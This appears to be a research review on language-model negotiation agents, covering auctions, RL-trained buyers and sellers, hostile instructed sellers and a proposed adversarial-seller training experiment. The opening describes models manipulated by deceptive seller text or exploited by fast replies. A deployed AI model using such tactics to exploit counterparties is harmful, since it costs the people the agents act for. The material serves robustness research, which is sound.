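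Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to manipulate but one of the easiest to exploit by replying quickly. A business can benefit from this bias without being hostile or even aware of it. If its sales rise whenever it replies faster, an ordinary learning algorithm will favour speed over better prices. Training the shopping agent only against deceptive text wouldn't address this. A developer could instead have the software wait for several offers and show them to the model together, in random order.

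When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, consumers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses, however many they saw.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The businesses also didn't learn between transactions, so the experiments measure weaknesses that an adaptive seller could exploit, but not how much it would gain.

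### What each side knows

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, tests how agents use information about the other side. It placed ten language models in three kinds of market and told each agent to maximise its own gain. With "coarse" information, agents learned only general facts, such as how the other side ranked the goods. With "full" information, they learned everyone's exact values and costs.

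The largest losses came in auctions with three buyers and three sellers, who each submitted one price. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and a seller's cost is 60. With limited information, the buyer might bid 90 and the seller ask 70, and the trade creates a gain of 40. If each knows the other's limit, the buyer might bid 65 and the seller ask 95, so they don't trade and both get nothing.

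The table shows the percentage of the maximum possible gain that agents achieved when both sides used the same model. In the trading game, two agents exchanged goods they valued differently.

| Market and model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Auction: Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction: Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction: GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction: Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
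| Trading game: GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trading game: Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Trading game: GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

In the auctions, the matching would have allowed Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to achieve more than 99% of the possible gain even with full information, but they fell short because they demanded too much. Each auction took place only once, so agents couldn't learn from a failed trade. Repeated auctions might produce more moderate prices.

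The trading results depended on how hard it was to find a good exchange. With two kinds of goods, full information helped some models and hurt others. With ten kinds, it increased gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's gains almost unchanged.

When agents bargained over the price of a single item, full information could lead to more deals but on more lopsided terms. With up to six messages, it raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they made the first offer and 17.4% when buyers did.

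The auction losses also appeared when different models were paired. Erdogan and colleagues tested all six pairings of four models, and full information reduced gains in every one, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. Their confidence intervals account for variation between markets but not for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt, so small differences are less certain than the intervals suggest.

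A builder should therefore choose what the adversary can observe separately from its objective. Spooner and Savani let their adversary see the market maker's inventory, which real traders usually can't. This is a sensible precaution if the information might leak, but it may also make the agent more cautious than necessary. In a zero-sum game, information can only help the adversary at the agent's expense, but in these auctions both sides had more information and both could lose. A builder should therefore also test the agent against profit-seeking counterparts with different amounts of information.

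## Worked case: negotiation between language-model agents

Worst-case training is hard to apply to negotiation because both sides can gain from a deal. The most damaging seller is therefore one that refuses every offer, and a buyer learns nothing from training against that seller.

Each side also has a private reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. If a seller turns down 90 for an item the buyer values at 100, it may be bluffing, or its costs may be 95. A builder therefore can't treat every refusal as hostile. In a third of the tournament negotiations between language models in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), no price suited both sides. Even when a suitable price exists, perfect negotiators will miss some worthwhile deals. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in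 1983 that when both reservation prices are private, no trading rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if participation is voluntary and no outsider pays a subsidy.

Finally, the agents write free text. This gives the seller more possible moves than anyone can list, and it makes results hard to score. If the seller writes "I might manage 80", a program can't determine whether that is an offer.

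### How builders train a negotiator

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, solved the scoring problem by separating talk from binding moves. Each reply contains reasoning hidden from the other side, a message, and a formal action, such as offering 35 or accepting, which is the only part that counts.

They trained a buyer based on Qwen3, an open-weight model, in a version with 30 billion parameters. One update works as follows:

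1. Choose 64 products, each with a hidden budget B for the buyer and a hidden cost C for the seller.
2. Have the buyer negotiate over each product eight times with the same seller, for up to six rounds.
3. Score every negotiation with a formula.
4. Compare the eight scores for each product, and make the buyer's choices in the better negotiations more likely.

A deal at price P earns the buyer

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}.$$

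With a budget of 100 and a cost of 60, a price of 61 scores 0.975 and a price of 80 scores 0.5. No deal scores 0, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1. A program can calculate these scores, so no person or model has to judge how well the buyer negotiated.

The seller was an untrained copy of the same model and stayed fixed throughout. Software also blocked any seller reply that offered a price below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller's mistakes.

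At first, the buyer opened close to its budget. It learned to open much lower, eventually so low that the seller often walked away between updates 12 and 20. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly, and deals became more frequent again. After update 30 it lowered them again but still closed about 90% of possible deals. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the buyer becoming more persuasive, although better timing of its price offers could have the same effect.

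In one test, the product was a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24, and the buyer had a budget of $56. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and offered its whole budget on its second turn. The trained buyer opened at $10 and settled at $30, keeping 79% of the possible gain.

### Sellers with instructions to be difficult

Liu and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 new products. In three of the tests, they added a short instruction telling the seller to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost every offer. In another, they replaced the seller with GPT-5.4, a leading model at the time. The table shows average rewards, with GPT-5.4 using high reasoning effort in both roles.

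| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| Begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 |
| Refusing | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 |

Two of the trained buyer's average rewards may be too high. It made a deal in 77% of negotiations with the begging seller and reportedly kept 70% of the gain when it did, which would make its average reward about 0.54, not 0.695, unless the 70% already counts failed negotiations as zero. The same calculation gives 0.31 instead of 0.408 against the GPT-5.4 seller. Even with the lower figures, the trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4.

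The trained buyer earned a lower reward against the GPT-5.4 seller, which had no instruction to be hostile, than against the insulting seller. A capable opponent pursuing its own profit may therefore be a harder test than a weaker, insulting one.

None of these sellers had learned anything about the buyer. A seller instructed to refuse will do so whether or not refusing is profitable, but a trained seller could learn when it is. In the cologne negotiation, the buyer said "I can go no higher" at $30, with $26 of its budget left. A seller that had negotiated with this buyer thousands of times might learn to ignore the claim.

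The result against the refusing seller is also hard to interpret without knowing the most a buyer could have earned. A reward of 0.117 would be excellent if the best possible were 0.15 and poor if it were 0.6. Measuring regret would distinguish these cases.

### What a tournament reveals

Bergemann and colleagues had five models negotiate with one another: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since overtaken all five. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. In 400 of the listings, a deal could benefit both sides. The table shows the share of the possible gain that each model captured in those 400, counting failed negotiations as zero.

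| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers had an advantage because they named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, so it still reached a deal in 95.6% of its negotiations. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it had the smallest share of the gain and the lowest deal rate of any buyer, 86.4%.

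The other 200 listings are more informative about robustness. The seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, so both sides should have walked away. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of these cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. Their averages across all five buyers were 2.3% and 1.9%, a fifth of those figures, so neither seller can have made any such sales to the other four buyers, and a test without o3 would have missed the weakness.

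The buyer bargained hard for itself, and the sellers conceded. It wasn't trying to make them lose money. A price floor enforced by software would have prevented all of these losses, but it wouldn't have improved the prices the sellers got elsewhere.

### Training against a fixed opponent

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself, then trained by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed.

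A fixed opponent keeps the rewards for each policy stable and prevents two learners from drifting into degenerate behaviour together. GPT-4.1 was also chosen as the fixed opponent because it already bargained well enough to teach the models something. Of these three reasons, only the risk of drifting together is a reason never to update the opponent. Stability doesn't require a permanently fixed opponent, because alternating training also gives each learner a stable target during its turn.

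Imitation and reinforcement learning had opposite effects on the models. Against GPT-4.1, the smaller model's share of the gain as a buyer rose from 22.4% to 40.8% after imitation, then fell to 20.4% after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which was not used in its training, its share rose from 11.2% to 36.1%, then fell to 11.6%. The larger model became so selective after imitation that, as a seller, it closed only 49.3% of possible deals with GPT-4.1, down from 97.3%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.0%.

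Bergemann and colleagues say the models learned to close deals because the reward for price was zero if they walked away but could be positive if they made a deal. The reward also gave a seller zero whether it walked away or sold at a loss. In cases with nothing to gain, the smaller model's rate of loss-making sales to o3-mini fell from 4% to 0.25% after imitation and rose to 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

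The missing penalty probably explains the loss-making sales. Liu and colleagues gave offers above the budget a score of −1, and the share of negotiations with such an offer fell from 10.35% to 0.10%.

But a bias towards closing deals can't fully explain the lower prices. After imitation, the smaller buyer closed 69.8% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and kept 40.8% of the gain from those deals, or 28.5% per negotiation on average. After reinforcement learning, it would have averaged 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. The second stage therefore reduced the earnings that the price part of the reward was meant to increase. That part contributed at most 1 of the reward's 2.5 points. The rest rewarded correctly formatted actions and consistent offers, which may have dominated the training.

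Another risk, which Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model trained against a fixed opponent may learn tactics that work only on that opponent. They suggest training it against several models or earlier versions of itself. Both would give the model more varied opponents, but neither searches for its weaknesses.

### A seller trained against the trained buyer

Of these studies, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) comes closest to using a trained adversary. It is a follow-up by much of the team that trained the buyer. They trained a seller against three frozen copies of that buyer, with low, medium and high budgets that the seller couldn't see. The seller could send at most seven messages in total and three to any one buyer, so it had to choose how to divide them.

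The seller's reward was its profit divided by the difference between the list price and its cost, capped at 1. Walking away earned 0, and breaking the rules, for example by selling below cost, earned −1.

The seller first learned not to go below its cost. The share of negotiations in which it did fell from about 25% to 0.5% in the first 12 updates. It then learned to close more deals. It began to get better prices and find the buyer with the most to spend only after update 30.

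| Seller | Average reward | Deals closed | Deals made with the highest-budget buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.580 | 82.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 38.2% |
| Same model, untrained | −0.151 | 35.5% | 57.1% |

GPT-5.1 contacted nearly all the buyers but rarely worked out which had the highest budget. The trained seller often repeated the list price and watched which buyers raised their bids. In one negotiation, over a baby product with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75, two such replies moved a buyer from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50. The buyer had a budget of $38.37, so it kept only 30% of the possible gain, compared with an average of 84% on its deals with the ordinary seller in its own tests.

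One transcript can't show how often this happened, and competition between buyers also helped the seller choose a good customer. But the transcript fits the pattern from Go, where an agent with an excellent record can lose to an opponent trained against it.

The seller did less well relative to other models in a second test, with five buyers, nine messages and no control over the buyers' opening bids. It scored 0.540, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.400. Opening bids revealed more about budgets in this test, which made the task easier for every model. The buyers came from three stages of a single training run, so they were less varied than five independently built agents would be.

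This seller is a realistic opponent because it pursues its own profit and has no incentive to sabotage itself. However, the buyers never had a chance to respond. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to train both sides and see whether their behavior stabilizes or their opening offers keep getting more extreme.

### Knowing what the buyer wants is not enough

An easier way to create a strong adversary might be to tell an ordinary model the buyer's secrets. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Two copies of a large Qwen3 model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each condition.

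A seller with this list should have conceded terms it cared little about and asked for a higher price in return. Instead, when only the seller was informed, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal. The seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. That drop is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%.

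The models identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly in their written reasoning. But sellers tended to use this knowledge to accommodate the buyer, often without getting anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues also required both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among informed pairs, this raised the rate of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not make the agreements more efficient.

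Giving a model full information therefore doesn't automatically make it a dangerous opponent, at least when there are many terms to trade. The newer models that Erdogan and colleagues tested did exploit full information when they bargained over a single price, which takes less planning. A builder who wants an opponent that reliably uses the information it has will probably have to train it to do so.

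### Is a fixed policy too cautious?

Worst-case training usually produces a fixed policy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a separate team mostly at Google Research, argue in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* that such policies can be much too conservative when agents negotiate repeatedly. They prove that no policy is best against every opponent in their two negotiation games, and that for any policy there is an opponent against which it earns at most 1/M of what it could have earned, where M is the number of messages the agent can send.

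One worst-case opponent is a seller that gives good terms only to buyers that open with a secret password. With M possible opening messages, there is always one that the buyer sends with probability 1/M or less, and that one could be the password.

This is a weak argument against worst-case training because it applies to every fixed policy, however the builder trained it. The password seller also loses profit whenever it refuses a good offer, so Lauffer and colleagues' rationality requirement would exclude it in any simple version of the game. A buyer that adapts would do little better than a fixed one, because it could never try all the possible passwords.

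A stronger argument is that, as in matching pennies, an agent that settles for its guaranteed payoff misses out on gains from the other side's mistakes. Over many negotiations with the same supplier, those gains can add up to a lot.

The Google team's alternative leaves the model's weights unchanged and does more computation before each message:

1. The agent drafts five different strategies and writes a message for each.
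2. A second model reads the transcripts of earlier negotiations and imitates the opponent.
3. The agent plays out the rest of the negotiation against this imitation, once for each message.
4. It sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

This approximates fictitious play against the opponent's average past behaviour, with some randomness added. In small games, the exact version's external regret grows only as √T over T rounds.

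The quality of the imitation limits the method. Let ε_h be the largest error in the probability that the imitation gives to any set of replies at turn h. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimated value V̂ of a position satisfies

$$|\hat V-V|\le\sum_h \varepsilon_h,$$

where V is the true value and the sum covers the opponent's remaining turns. With five replies to come and an error of 0.05 in each, the estimate could be wrong by 0.25. One message could look that much better than it is and another that much worse, so the agent could lose up to 0.5 by choosing the wrong one.

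In tests with Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, the method gave the largest average improvement in 11 of 12 combinations of model, game and role. As a buyer, Qwen3 improved by 10.0 points of reward, compared with 4.1 with the next-best method. But some of the differences were tiny. As a seller, Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 2.80 points, compared with 2.78 when it drafted its messages without first planning different strategies. Each result is an average of only ten runs.

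Giving a model only the transcripts was usually not enough. In 20 successive negotiations between copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, most pairs of instructions led to no improvement from the first five negotiations to the last five. Asking a model to imagine the simulations in its reasoning also worked less well than running them separately.

Liu and colleagues at Google compared their method only with others that leave the weights unchanged, so these tests don't show how it would do against a negotiator trained for the worst case. The method may also be open to manipulation because it follows past averages, like the learner in Hartline's example. The imitation is also instructed to assume a favourable reply when unsure. This encourages the agent to try new offers, but it could be costly against a seller that has just changed tactics.

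A builder could reduce this risk by simulating each message against both the imitation and a hard bargainer, then weighting the results by how much the builder trusts the imitation. The restricted Nash response in poker uses the same idea, but it has a guarantee that this method lacks.

### The model or the instructions

A supplier can change its selling agent by replacing the model, rewriting the instructions or changing the software around them. A builder has to know which of these changes matter most before deciding how to vary the opponents in a test.

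In Anthropic's Project Swap, the model mattered more than the instructions. The tournament results are consistent with this. All five models received the same instruction template, including advice on bargaining, but as a buyer, o3 captured more than twice as much of the gain as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the opponent. The Google team tried seven styles, including cunning, desperate, fair and tit-for-tat, and none was best against all the others. A test with a single hostile instruction may therefore miss the style that would do the most damage.

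The software around a model can matter too. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating tariffs and shares of trade, then applies production limits and calculates an economic score for each country. Every language-model agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the results can't show how much the choice of model matters.

An agent that reasoned step by step reached agreement 75% of the time and scored 57.1. TACTIC, an agent with added memory, planning and profiles of its opponents, reached agreement 85% of the time and scored 68.8. Over 20 successive games against a fixed opponent, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that kept no memory between games ended at 65.2. A selling agent can therefore become a tougher counterpart over time even if nobody retrains its model.

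Kong and colleagues designed TACTIC for their own simulation, and they warn that its advantage may not carry over to simpler bargaining. Agreement rate is a poor measure of a negotiator, because some agreements in the simulation were invalid and others promised goods that the exporter couldn't deliver.

Training can outweigh all of these differences. In the tests with the ordinary seller, training raised the 30-billion-parameter buyer's reward from 0.013 to 0.766, while the untrained models' rewards ranged from −0.218 to 0.402.

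### Training a seller as an adversary

None of these studies trains a seller to reduce the buyer's earnings. A builder could run that experiment with the same products and scoring method, as long as the seller isn't rewarded for refusing every offer.

One option is to reward the seller for its own share of the gain, s, and subtract a penalty for the buyer's share, which is 1 − s:

$$r=s-\lambda(1-s).$$

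The seller earns 0 if there is no deal, so it prefers no deal whenever its share would be below λ/(1 + λ). In the example with a cost of 60 and a budget of 100, a seller with λ = 0 gains from any price above 60. A seller with λ = 1 does better to refuse any price below 80, and one with λ = 3 any price below 90. As λ grows without limit, the seller becomes the one that refuses every offer. λ works much like the limit on the adversary's force in Pinto and colleagues' walking robots, and a builder can raise λ up to the point where the buyer stops learning.

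The experiment could go as follows:

1. Freeze the trained buyer, and have software enforce its budget and the seller's cost.
2. Train several sellers against it with λ set to 0, 1 and 3, starting from different models. The program needs the buyer's budget to calculate the reward, but the seller must not see it.
3. Compare the buyer's results against these sellers with its results against sellers that merely have instructions to be difficult.
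4. Repeat the matches with all messages removed, so that the agents exchange only formal offers.
5. Retrain one copy of the buyer against a mixture of ordinary and adversarial sellers. Give a second copy the same amount of practice against ordinary sellers with varied instructions.
6. Train new sellers against both copies, and report each copy's worst result alongside its earnings from ordinary sellers.

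If the trained sellers in step 3 do no more damage than the sellers given instructions, the easier test, using instructed sellers, may be good enough. If the trained sellers do much more damage, the results for begging, insulting and refusing sellers are weak evidence about the worst case.

Removing the messages would show whether the sellers had found a weakness in the buyer's pricing or in its response to language. A builder can fix a pricing weakness by training the buyer on numbers alone, which takes much less compute. If the sellers succeed through false deadlines or invented rival offers, the buyer needs to train on real text rather than altered embeddings.

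The second copy of the buyer is a control, because variety alone might account for any improvement. In one of the market-making studies, training under random conditions provided most of the benefit of training against an adversary.

The amount of computation looks manageable. Sixty updates of 512 negotiations each come to about 31,000 negotiations, so ten sellers would need about 310,000. Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer on 128 products with four attempts each and got standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.02, which is precise enough to detect a difference of 0.1 between the two copies.

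If the builder repeats the cycle, it should also track opening offers and deal rates. When a buyer learns to open lower, the next seller may learn to hold out longer, until few negotiations end in a deal. If these figures swing from one cycle to the next, each new buyer should also face the earlier sellers.
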